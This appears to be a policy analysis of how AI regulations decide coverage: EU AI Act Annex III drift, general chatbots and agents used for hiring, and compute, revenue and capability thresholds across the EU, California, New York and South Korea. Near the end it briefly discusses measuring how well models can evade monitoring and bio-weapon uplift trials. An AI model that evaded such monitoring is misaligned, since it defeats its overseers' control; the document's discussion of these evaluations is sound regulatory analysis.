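Member states and the Commission have a reasonable reply to the criticism that the process is slow. Companies and standards bodies are still preparing for the current entries, and the first technical standard appeared only in October 2026. If the list changed every year, a provider that had just organised its testing and documentation around one version of Annex III would have to start again.

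The strict conditions for removal strengthen this argument. If the Commission adds a use by mistake, it may not be able to remove it until it can show that no significant risk remains. It makes sense to require good evidence before making a decision that is hard to reverse. But waiting for that evidence leaves more time in which an unlisted system can harm people, and those people have less influence over the timetable than providers do.

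The Commission will also have to wait longer for experience than it expected when it wrote the review, because the duties for Annex III systems now begin in December 2027. It will have no experience of them for its 2026 and 2027 reviews, and at most eight months' worth for its review of the areas, due by August 2028. If it continues to treat lack of experience as sufficient reason to change nothing, Annex III could keep its present entries until nearly the end of the decade.

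According to the first annual review, the second was due in 2026, but the Commission doesn't appear to have published it by early December. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) describes the November meetings of the two bodies most likely to discuss it, and mentions no new review. Member states compared their experience with the bans at the AI Board on 18 November. Two days earlier, the Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, considered AI companions as a topic for its advice, though nobody has proposed an entry for these chatbots.

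### Speed without a veto

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets its list by memo, which avoids nearly all of these delays. It shortened the list without a vote in Congress, and it could add companion chatbots or tenant screening just as quickly if a federal agency used them.

The same freedom makes OMB's list easy to weaken. OMB dropped emotion detection and the copying of a person's voice without having to show that either had become safe. Under Article 7, the Commission would have to show that a use had become safe before removing it, and Parliament or the Council could still block the removal. Annex III is therefore slow to cover new dangers, but fairly hard for the Commission to weaken if its priorities change.

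The two sets of rules bind different parties, which justifies part of the difference. OMB's memo applies to other parts of the same government, which can adjust to new orders at public expense. Annex III applies to private companies, which have to pay for compliance themselves and may face fines, so they have a stronger claim to advance notice and a say in the result.

The EU's safeguards, however, apply only to the Commission, which must prove that a use is no longer dangerous before removing it from Annex III. Parliament and the Council can change any part of the Act by passing another law, without meeting the conditions for removal. In July 2026 they postponed the duties for every use in Annex III by 16 months.

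## How coverage changes while the entry stays the same

The July 2026 amendment narrowed the definition of "safety component". This changed what the infrastructure entry in Annex III covers, even though the text of the annex stayed the same.

Drift is a change in what a list covers in practice while the text of its entries stays the same. Legal drift comes from changes in the rules around an entry, such as definitions, official guidelines and other laws that the entry relies on. Technical drift comes from changes in products and how people use them. If employers stop buying hiring software and ask a general chatbot to rank applicants instead, the hiring entry may cover fewer of the rankings that decide who gets an interview. Unlike legal drift, which leaves a published text, technical drift may leave no public trace.

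### The new meaning of "safety component"

The term "safety component" also helps decide which AI in lifts, toys and other regulated products is high-risk. As in the 2024 Act, a component qualifies if it has a safety function or if its failure endangers people's health and safety or property. The European Union decided that the old wording was too unclear and could make too many systems high-risk. The amendment defines a safety function by whether the provider intends the component to prevent or reduce risks. It also excludes AI that serves only non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.

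Despite that exclusion, AI built purely for convenience is still a safety component under the second test if its failure would endanger someone, so the change is smaller than it first appears.

The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 describe software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Its purpose is to save energy, but it is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire. Software that learns when a family is at home and schedules the heating is not a safety component, because a fault would only leave the home cold or raise the bill. Software that times the closing of lift doors qualifies because it could injure someone, while a toy's music recommender does not.

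The Commission based these examples on the old definition, but the new one would probably give the same results. The draft appeared 12 days after negotiators agreed on the amendment, and its explanation of "safety function" uses almost the same words as the final recitals. Much of the amendment therefore confirms a reading the Commission had already adopted.

Governments expected a larger effect. The Council of the European Union's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), an April note to member states' ambassadors, describes the new definition as a way to "clearly reduce" the number of high-risk systems. The law gives no estimate. The main effect may be on borderline products, whose providers can now point to a listed exclusion. Providers may also argue over whether the test is that a failure "could" endanger people, as in the draft guidelines, or that it "would",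 as in the amendment.

The two tests also differ in how much control the provider has over the result. A provider decides what its system is for and writes the documents that prove it, but those documents can't change whether a failure would cause a gas leak. The failure test therefore protects better against companies that relabel safety software as an efficiency tool.

Coverage can change without an amendment to the AI Act because Annex I lists product laws instead of individual products. If lawmakers extended the toy law to a new kind of toy, AI in that toy could become high-risk. If they stopped requiring outside assessment for some lifts, AI in those lifts would no longer be high-risk.

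### Same label, fewer duties

A product can also keep its high-risk status but lose some of the duties that come with it. Under a new paragraph in Article 2, the Commission can limit specific AI Act duties, including risk management, data quality and human oversight, for products whose own law gives equal or better protection. These limits must not lower overall protection, and Parliament or the Council can block them. The Commission has to adopt these measures by 2 August 2027, a year before the duties for AI in products begin.

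Avoiding duplicate duties is a reasonable aim, because a manufacturer gains nothing from documenting the same risk twice, but it is hard to decide which duties count as equal. Suppose a medical device law requires thorough testing for injuries but barely addresses whether a device works equally well for all patients. The Commission could fairly drop a duplicate duty on physical safety, but it would need a separate reason to drop the duty to check training data for bias.

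### The fight over whole product sectors

Parliament wanted to go much further and proposed moving every law in Section A of Annex I to Section B, including those on medical devices, toys, lifts and machinery. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, but they apply to products in Section B only once lawmakers or the Commission have written them into the product's own law.

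The Council of the European Union reported no support among governments for such a "radical change". It warned that the change would largely exempt these sectors from the high-risk rules for the foreseeable future and make rules inconsistent across sectors. The government chairing the Council drafted a five-part compromise and asked the others which further concessions they could accept if Parliament refused it.

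| Proposal in April 2026 | Law of July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Limit AI Act duties where product law has similar ones, through measures that Parliament can't veto | Adopted, but Parliament and the Council can each veto the measures |
| Guidelines on combining AI Act and product procedures | Due by 1 August 2027 |
| Narrower definition of "safety component" | Adopted |
| Clarify that risk management need not cover risks the AI doesn't affect | No such change to the article on risk management |
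| Let manufacturers keep their choice of assessment procedure | Adopted |
| Possible concession: standards that link the AI Act with product laws | The Commission must request them |
| Possible concession: clarify which product risks count | Products assessed only for other risks, such as radio interference, don't count |
| Possible concession: move some laws, such as machinery, to Section B | Only machinery moved |

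Parliament therefore got one of the twelve laws in Section A moved, and it also got most of the Council's smaller concessions. The Council kept the structure of the Act, but the power to limit duties could still be used to give Parliament some of what it wanted, one requirement at a time.

The European Union moved machinery by openly changing the list, so the move isn't drift in the strict sense. The Commission must write matching AI requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For example, the manufacturer of a camera system that stops a robot arm when a worker comes too close will still have to meet requirements on matters such as testing, record-keeping and incident reports, but under the machinery law. The European Union's list of articles to carry over leaves out Article 26, which sets out the deployer's duties. A factory that installs the robot will therefore have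 none of those duties for it, though workplace safety law still applies.

### One assistant, many listed uses

Annex III works best when each product has one use. The same general assistant can rank job applicants, mark essays and assess borrowers, and each use falls under a different entry.

In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) asks what ChatGPT's intended purpose is, and suggests that it might be answering questions, automating work and providing comfort at once. He distinguishes such a system's technical function, producing text from a prompt, from the roles people give it, such as therapist or reviewer. People can give it more roles without any change to its technical function.

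The Act, however, has the provider classify a system before it goes on sale. A provider could classify its assistant correctly on the first day and find a year later that thousands of customers use it for hiring.

The European Commission's draft guidelines count high-risk uses, particularly feasible and foreseeable ones, as part of the purpose of an assistant sold for almost anything. To avoid this, a provider must set clear, concrete limits and state them consistently in all its material, not just exclude those uses in its terms of service. "Use responsibly" would presumably be too vague, while "do not use this product to assess job applicants" would be concrete enough.

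### When agents divide the work

An AI agent is a system that plans a task and carries out several steps by itself, using tools such as email, calendars and databases. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that neither the Act nor the draft technical standards use "agent" as a legal category. An agent's classification depends on the field it works in, what it does to the outside world, and whose rights it affects.

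They sort agents into nine groups and match each group's actions to the laws that apply. A recruitment agent that screens and ranks applicants is high-risk from the start. A customer service agent that looks up orders and pays refunds is mainly subject to transparency and data protection rules, but it becomes high-risk if a company builds it into credit or insurance decisions. An accounting agent that processes invoices becomes high-risk if it also judges people's creditworthiness. An agent can therefore come under an entry when somebody connects it to another database.

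The European Commission's rule against dividing a product into harmless-looking pieces also covers agents. A tool that only schedules interviews can normally use the filter, but not if it is part of a chain that also scores applicants and invites the best. A component stays outside only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't feed into the decision.

The rule is harder to apply to an agent that chooses its tools while it works. Suppose an office agent receives the instruction "fill the receptionist job" and combines a CV reader, a web search and an email program from three companies. None of the three companies configured that chain for hiring, and it didn't exist when they classified their products. The company that sold the agent as able to handle such an instruction is the best candidate for the provider's role, but the draft doesn't settle this.

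Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour changes in ways that nobody can trace. A provider has to distinguish adaptation it planned for from a change big enough to need a new assessment, and it can't do that without a record of what changed. The researchers base their argument on the law and on draft standards from January 2026, and they did not test any agents. The argument is still convincing, but how widely it applies depends on how many agents are untraceable. A provider that logs every action and tests each update may be able to comply. The researchers advise providers to start with a full inventory of the agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people.

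### A manager ranks applicants with a chatbot

Suppose it is early 2028 and the duties for Annex III systems have begun. A hotel manager has 80 applications for a receptionist's job. She pastes the CVs into a general chatbot, asks it to rank them, and interviews the top eight.

As with the CV-ranking software, this use still falls under the hiring entry despite the filter and her freedom to ignore the ranking. Each party's obligations depend mostly on how the maker presented the chatbot.

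| How the tool reached the manager | Who is the provider? | What the hotel owes |
|---|---|---|
| The maker offers the chatbot for almost any task, without consistent limits | The maker | A deployer's duties |
| The maker's terms forbid hiring, but its advertising shows the chatbot sorting CVs | The maker | A deployer's duties |
| The maker clearly rules out hiring in all its material | Probably the hotel, if it has changed the chatbot's purpose | A provider's duties as well as a deployer's |
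| A software firm sells a recruiting tool built on the same model | The software firm | A deployer's duties |

In the first two cases, the maker should have met the high-risk requirements before selling the chatbot, and the hotel has only lighter duties, such as overseeing the ranking and keeping the logs. In the last case, the software firm has the provider's duties, while the maker of the underlying model has separate duties that don't depend on how the model is used.

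The third case is the hardest, because the hotel becomes a provider under Article 25 only if it has changed the chatbot's purpose. If the hotel chain gives all its managers a saved prompt for ranking applicants, it has fairly clearly changed that purpose. If one manager uses the chatbot to rank applicants once and tells nobody, this is less clear. The Act defines intended purpose by what a provider states in its documents, and the manager has written none. A lawyer could call her ranking a misuse of the chatbot, which would leave the applicants without a provider responsible for it. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, and they should address this case.

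A hotel can't realistically complete a conformity assessment for a chatbot whose training data it has never seen, so in practice the rule works like a ban. The hotel must either stop using the chatbot for hiring or buy a tool built for it.

A hotel that wants to continue can't rely on the original maker's duty to help, because that duty doesn't apply if the maker clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. But another paragraph of Article 25, which the European Union also amended, requires anyone who supplies an AI system or model for use in a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and access that the provider needs. That paragraph has no exemption for makers who ruled out such uses, so the hotel could argue that it is still entitled to some information. Breaking either paragraph can now lead to a fine.

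A complaint from a rejected applicant could involve two regulators. If one company made both the chatbot and its model, only the Commission's AI Office supervises that company, apart from some exceptions that don't include hiring. The hotel, as a deployer, answers to its national authority. Parliament wanted national authorities to be able to step in when the AI Office didn't act. Under the final law, they can ask the AI Office to look into a case, and it has four months to say whether it will act.

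### When an updated system becomes a new one

The chatbot may also change after its provider has assessed it. The Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

To illustrate the problem, Ferrario describes a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak hits older people, so the provider retrains the system overnight for about a month and adds measures to reduce age-related unfairness. The hospital's engineers also make changes. The provider insists it is the same system because its accuracy is stable, but many clinicians disagree.

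Under his proposed test, a system stays the same only if there is no change in its technical function, its commitments on matters such as accuracy and fairness, or how well it meets those commitments overall. The hospital system would probably count as new, unless the provider had planned the changes in advance. To avoid a reassessment after every small update, he would combine the measurements into one overall level with a few broad bands, and consider a new assessment only when the system moves to a different band.

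A combined level would be easier to monitor than a dozen separate measures, but it could hide an important change in one of them. A hiring tool might become more accurate overall but less fair to older applicants while staying at the same level. Ferrario accepts that a temporary fall in one measure may be tolerable if the others stay high. A separate minimum for fairness would be safer, because better predictions about other applicants don't help older ones.

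He also finds that the Act has no test for whether two stand-alone systems on sale at the same time count as the same system. If a firm sells one hiring tool under five brand names and an authority finds that one version rejects women unfairly, the authority has to decide without guidance from the Act whether its findings apply to the other four.

Neither the Act's test nor Ferrario's would necessarily detect the hotel manager's new use of the chatbot, because its design, function and accuracy could stay the same while its users move from writing menus to ranking applicants. Ferrario's other recommendation is more useful here. He wants providers to document the roles that people may give a system, including unintended ones, and regulators to encourage or require continued checks after sale.

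The exemption for systems already on the market also continues when customers start using them in new ways, because only a change in design ends it. Frequent updates will probably end the exemption for most leading chatbots, but a company that leaves an old chatbot unchanged could keep the exemption for years.

### Does this make every assistant high-risk?

Taken literally, the draft guidelines could make almost any general assistant high-risk. A maker that didn't state limits on its assistant's use might have to meet the requirements for hiring, credit, exams and court work, even if most customers only wanted help with emails.

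The draft also faces a legal objection, because it relies partly on foreseeable uses to decide a system's intended purpose, while the Act treats reasonably foreseeable misuse as outside that purpose. A court could find that the draft goes too far, especially if a maker had merely stayed silent about hiring. The objection is weaker if the maker advertises its assistant for "any task", because that includes hiring.

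The draft also lets makers leave the category by setting consistent limits, and capability alone doesn't make a system high-risk. For example, the European Commission explains in a footnote that software for evaluating business tenders isn't high-risk just because it could theoretically assess an offer from a self-employed person.

A narrower reading, which counted only products that explicitly advertise a listed use, would cause a different problem. Suppose 1,000 employers used AI to rank applicants, 900 with specialised hiring software and 100 with general chatbots. The entry would cover 90% of the employers. If the numbers were reversed a few years later, it would cover 10%, though nobody had amended it. The makers of specialised software would still pay for compliance and would lose customers to chatbot makers that didn't. Defenders of the broad reading can fairly say that anything narrower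 would gradually leave the list covering very little.

The broad reading is better, but it may not prevent this either. Writing a consistent exclusion costs far less than a conformity assessment, so most large makers will probably write one. The chatbots would then no longer count as high-risk, and the duties would fall on hotels and other employers that can't carry them out.

The final guidelines could reduce this risk by including a test of whether the product itself reflects the exclusion. A chatbot that receives 80 CVs and a request to rank them could decline, or at least warn the user. The new bans on sexual deepfakes already require reasonable safeguards of this kind. The chatbot would mistakenly block some harmless requests, such as one from a careers adviser comparing sample CVs, but that is a minor drawback if the maker really doesn't want its product used for hiring.

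### How a regulator could spot drift

Drift is easiest to see when an authority compares what companies register with what people actually do. Several signs would justify a closer look:

- The number of hiring tools in the EU database stays flat or falls while surveys show more employers using AI to choose applicants.
- A product's description changes from "safety monitoring" to "performance optimisation", but the software and the consequences of its failure stay the same.
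- Advertising, templates or customer stories show a use that the provider's terms exclude.
- A system's change log shows many updates but no new conformity assessment.
- An agent gains access to new databases or tools that affect people's jobs, loans or benefits.
- Complaints about a listed use mostly concern products that aren't in the database.

Some of the evidence should already be in providers' files. Ferrario's audit checklist includes version numbers, change logs, signs of declining performance and incident records. The inventory that Nannini and colleagues recommend would let an authority compare an agent's connections on two dates. For the chatbots it supervises, the AI Office can demand information, order companies to keep data and inspect their premises. It could ask a maker to estimate how many requests involve ranking job applicants, without collecting the conversations.

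Authorities also need a baseline. A survey of employers in 2027, before the duties begin, would show how many use specialised software and how many use general chatbots. Without it, later changes in registrations would be hard to interpret, since companies merge and drop products for ordinary reasons. But if registrations fell while more employers reported ranking applicants with chatbots, drift would be the most likely explanation.

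## Triggers based on what a model can do

A chatbot maker can change its product's intended purpose by rewriting the instructions, but it can't change how much computation it spent on training the model. Some lawmakers have therefore tied duties to the model or to the company that built it, whatever customers do with the product. They have three main options:

- training compute, meaning the number of calculations it took to train the model;
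- measured capability, meaning what the model can do in tests, such as helping a novice make a weapon;
- the size of the developer, usually its revenue or its spending on training.

Training compute is a stand-in for capability because models trained with more computation have generally been more capable. A company can also estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test.

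### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on providers of models with "systemic risk". Pinsent Masons quotes the definition, which covers risks that are specific to very capable models, significantly affect the EU market and can spread widely. These providers must test their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft.

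Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as multiplications. This figure is the total for training, though some summaries wrongly give it "per second".

The European Commission's *Article 52* gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after its model crosses the threshold, or after it learns that the model will. The provider can argue at the same time that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), that argument must be based on the model's capabilities. A company might succeed if it trained its model inefficiently and the model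 is far less capable than the leading ones. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

The Commission can also designate a model that is below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It must then consider the criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*, a copy of the Act's list:

- the number of parameters, which are the values a model adjusts during training;
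- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy use;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- results on benchmarks, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users;
- the number of registered end users.

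These criteria, like those for adding a use to Annex III, are not weighted. A small model that performs unusually well in biology could qualify on its benchmark results, but the Commission would first have to notice it. After six months, a provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation.

### Estimating a model's compute

A simple formula gives a good estimate of the compute for the main stage of training:

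C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training data. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

Two of Meta's models from 2024 fall on opposite sides of the EU line. Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

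6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The first model is below the threshold, and the second is nearly four times above it. The smaller model would also have crossed the threshold with the same number of parameters if Meta had trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, so N should count only those. The formula leaves out later training such as reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the developer's software rewards the good ones. As companies use more computing power for that stage, an estimate based only on parameters and tokens will fall further below the true total.

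### Higher lines in the United States and South Korea

California, New York and South Korea all chose 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU figure. Neither of Meta's two models comes close to it.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | South Korea AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | More than 10²⁵ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | At least 10²⁶ |
| Other conditions | None, but the provider can rebut the presumption | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | The same as California | State-of-the-art technology and potential for widespread, significant harm |
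| Main duties | Testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | Published safety framework, transparency reports and incident reports | Much the same, plus a disclosure statement | Risk management and incident response |
| Deadline for incident reports | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 24 hours |
| In force | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2026 |

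AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its threshold, as well as the original training run. A company could therefore cross that threshold months after it first released a model. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition.

The rules are less clear when one company builds on another's model. Suppose a company downloads a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train and spends another 2 × 10²⁵ on fine-tuning it. The total is above the threshold, but the company used less than a fifth of that computing power. California defines a frontier developer partly by the computing power "the person has used", so the company could argue that it isn't a frontier developer. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advises companies that substantially modify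 frontier models to check whether the New York law covers them.

South Korea's test covers only models that meet all three conditions. In the EU, by contrast, a model trained with enough compute is covered unless its provider can get it excluded. Eichen explains in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* that the Korean duties fall on the developer that trained the model, though a company that substantially modifies it may take them on.

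### Judging the company instead of the model

In California, companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP must publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents. Those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting affiliates, must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

A revenue test is easy to check from accounts, and it spares small companies much of the paperwork. Counting affiliates also stops a large company from avoiding the test by moving its model into a subsidiary with no sales. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A startup with $2 billion from investors and hardly any customers could train one of the most capable models and still face only the lighter duties. California's legislature acknowledged in the law that models from smaller companies may one day pose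 catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

New York first based its trigger on spending. According to Cooley, the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on computation for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The amended law of March 2026 replaced this with California's revenue test and dropped a requirement that a frontier model cost more than $100 million in compute.

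Spending is a better indicator than revenue of what a company can build, but a dollar threshold weakens as computing gets cheaper. If the price halves, a company can do twice as much training before it reaches $100 million. Even so, New York's old test would have covered the startup, which would escape the heavier duties under the new one.

South Korea uses company size for a narrower purpose, which is to decide which foreign companies without an office there must appoint a local representative. The requirement applies to those with annual revenue above 1 trillion won, AI revenue above 10 billion won, or at least a million daily users in the country. Size makes more sense here because the rule is about whether officials can reach the company, not how dangerous its model is.

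### Why compute is an unreliable guide

Companies keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Suppose a developer needs 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a certain level of skill in biology, and better methods cut that to a third each year. After one year it would need 10²⁵ FLOP. After two it would need about 3.3 × 10²⁴, well below the EU threshold, so the presumption would no longer apply even though the model would be just as dangerous.

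Distillation has a similar effect. A developer uses a large model's answers to train a smaller one, which can learn much of the same skill with a fraction of the compute. The EU guidelines add the original model's compute to the smaller model's total, according to Technology's Legal Edge. This works when one company owns both models, but it's harder to apply when a rival collects answers from a public chatbot, because the rival may not know how much compute went into the chatbot's model.

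New York's original law explicitly covered distilled models. Its definition, quoted in Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, included any smaller model that learned similar abilities from a larger model or its output. The 2026 amendment removed this language, so a distilled model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train now appears to fall outside the law even if it can do nearly everything the larger model can.

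A model can also become more useful after training if it spends longer on each question. Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before answering, and an operator can run several attempts and keep the best. Neither adds to training compute. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of model capabilities grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. The timing doesn't prove that these caused the faster growth, and reinforcement learning does count as training under the Californian and New York laws. But a threshold that ignores run-time compute will miss part of such a gain.

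Nobody outside the companies can be sure how many models are above the compute thresholds. Epoch AI, a research group, had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, from 12 developers, by June 2025. The Asia Business Daily reported in September 2025 that no model anywhere had reached South Korea's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but Epoch AI put Grok 4, which xAI had released that July, at about 5 × 10²⁶. South Korea's government still believed in January 2026 that no existing model met its criteria, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). The government may have been relying on its two other conditions by then, or it may have used a lower estimate for Grok 4, since developers seldom publish their compute.

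Compute is still useful despite these weaknesses, because a company can plan for a threshold before it spends any money, and an authority can check the figure against records of chips and electricity. It works best as a reason to look more closely at a model, which is roughly how the EU uses it. It works less well as the only way for a model to be covered, as in California and New York, where no official can designate a dangerous model that was trained with less compute than the threshold.

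### Testing whether a model can help make a weapon

Several AI companies have written safety frameworks that tie precautions to measured capability. Biology is the best-developed example. Anthropic has a lower threshold for models that could help people make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and a higher one for models that could help make new kinds.

To test what a model can do, developers can ask it hard questions about laboratory work, have experts probe it for dangerous advice, or compare people who use it with people who don't. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described a trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold, so it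 added filters to block dangerous answers and tightened security around the model's parameters.

Making a working weapon takes much more than a good plan. To test whether AI helps with the practical work, Hong and colleagues (February 2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models from mid-2025 or only the internet. Together, the tasks resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic code. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, and the difference was not significant.

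The result is only partly reassuring about those models, because the percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the trial probably could not have detected even a doubling of the completion rate. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, for instance, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, though that difference could be due to chance.

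In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), agreed with the judgement but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. His doubt seems justified, because a laboratory trial takes months and companies now release new models faster than that. Quick written tests can be done in time, but they measure the relevant ability less directly.

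### The company sets the threshold and marks the test

Anthropic decided for itself which side of each threshold its models were on. California's law doesn't change that, but it makes part of a voluntary commitment mandatory. A large developer must explain how it defines and tests its thresholds, what it does when a model crosses one, and how it uses outside assessors. It must then follow its own framework. According to Cooley, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California, and in New York it is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one.

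A company could therefore be penalized for ignoring a strict threshold but not for writing a loose one. The amendment to New York's law removed a firmer rule that prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also removed the requirement for a yearly audit by an outside body.

Outside assessors can help if they see enough and can tell others what they saw. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help competitors. That is a fair concern, but readers can't check METR's reasoning, so they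 have to trust its judgement.

Anthropic has since promised more access. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them data comparable to what its own risk teams see. Whether this makes the thresholds more credible will depend partly on whether those evaluators can publish their disagreements with the company.

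### A yardstick based on prediction

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after its main training and before reinforcement learning. This measure falls somewhere between compute and a test of specific skills.

The calculation starts from the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

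Loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(tᵢ)

Perplexity = e^loss

Here n is the number of tokens and p(tᵢ) is the probability the model assigned to the correct token at position i. Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's uncertainty is, on average, equivalent to a choice between two equally likely options.

OpenAI measures this on its own computer code, which it keeps out of the training data. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at around 0.76. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these values correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

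He wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman supported the general idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The Rupture Brief points out that neither essay provides for outside checks. Downes (2026), in a comment on the second essay with the same title, calls the plan a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if the milestones are demanding, but OpenAI has not yet specified them.

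The best argument for perplexity is that nobody has to guess which dangerous skill will appear next. A biology test can't detect an unexpected hacking ability, but a sharp fall in loss would at least be a warning. Perplexity also captures gains in efficiency, which a compute threshold misses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment that makes this point.

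The warning may not come early, however. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old pace but less than five months at the new one, leaving very little time to agree on a limit and build better monitoring.

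### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. Developers can change the loss figure by changing how they train or how they format the test. And a limit on the first stage of training would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

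Some of his evidence appears in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary. It compares OpenAI models' loss with their scores on Anthropic's capability index, where higher is better.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. That is a serious problem for a limit based on loss alone. Pachocki did mention "other measurements", so he and Kaplan may disagree more about how much weight to give perplexity than about the principle. Kaplan wants to combine measures of overall ability, of how well models can evade monitoring, and of how much AI speeds up AI research.

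The companies' figures are also hard to compare because each tests on its own code. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, adds that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one divides the page into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 0.9 and 0.6. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would fix this, but someone independent would need to hold the text to keep it secret from every company that trains on the internet.

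### Changing the thresholds

The compute threshold is easier to amend than Annex III in one respect, because the Commission doesn't have to prove that the models it releases from the presumption are safe. It can change the 10²⁵ figure by delegated act whenever this is necessary to reflect the state of the art, though Parliament and the Council can object.

| Trigger | Who can change it | Built-in review |
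|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold | Commission, by delegated act | When technology makes a change necessary |
| California's compute and revenue tests | State legislature | Yearly advice from the Department of Technology, first due by 1 January 2027 |
| New York's compute and revenue tests | State legislature | Yearly report from a new state office, from January 2028 |
| South Korea's compute threshold | Government, by decree | Not specified |
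| A company's own thresholds | The company | At least yearly for large developers under the California and New York laws |
| A shared perplexity limit | The companies that agree to it | Not yet decided |

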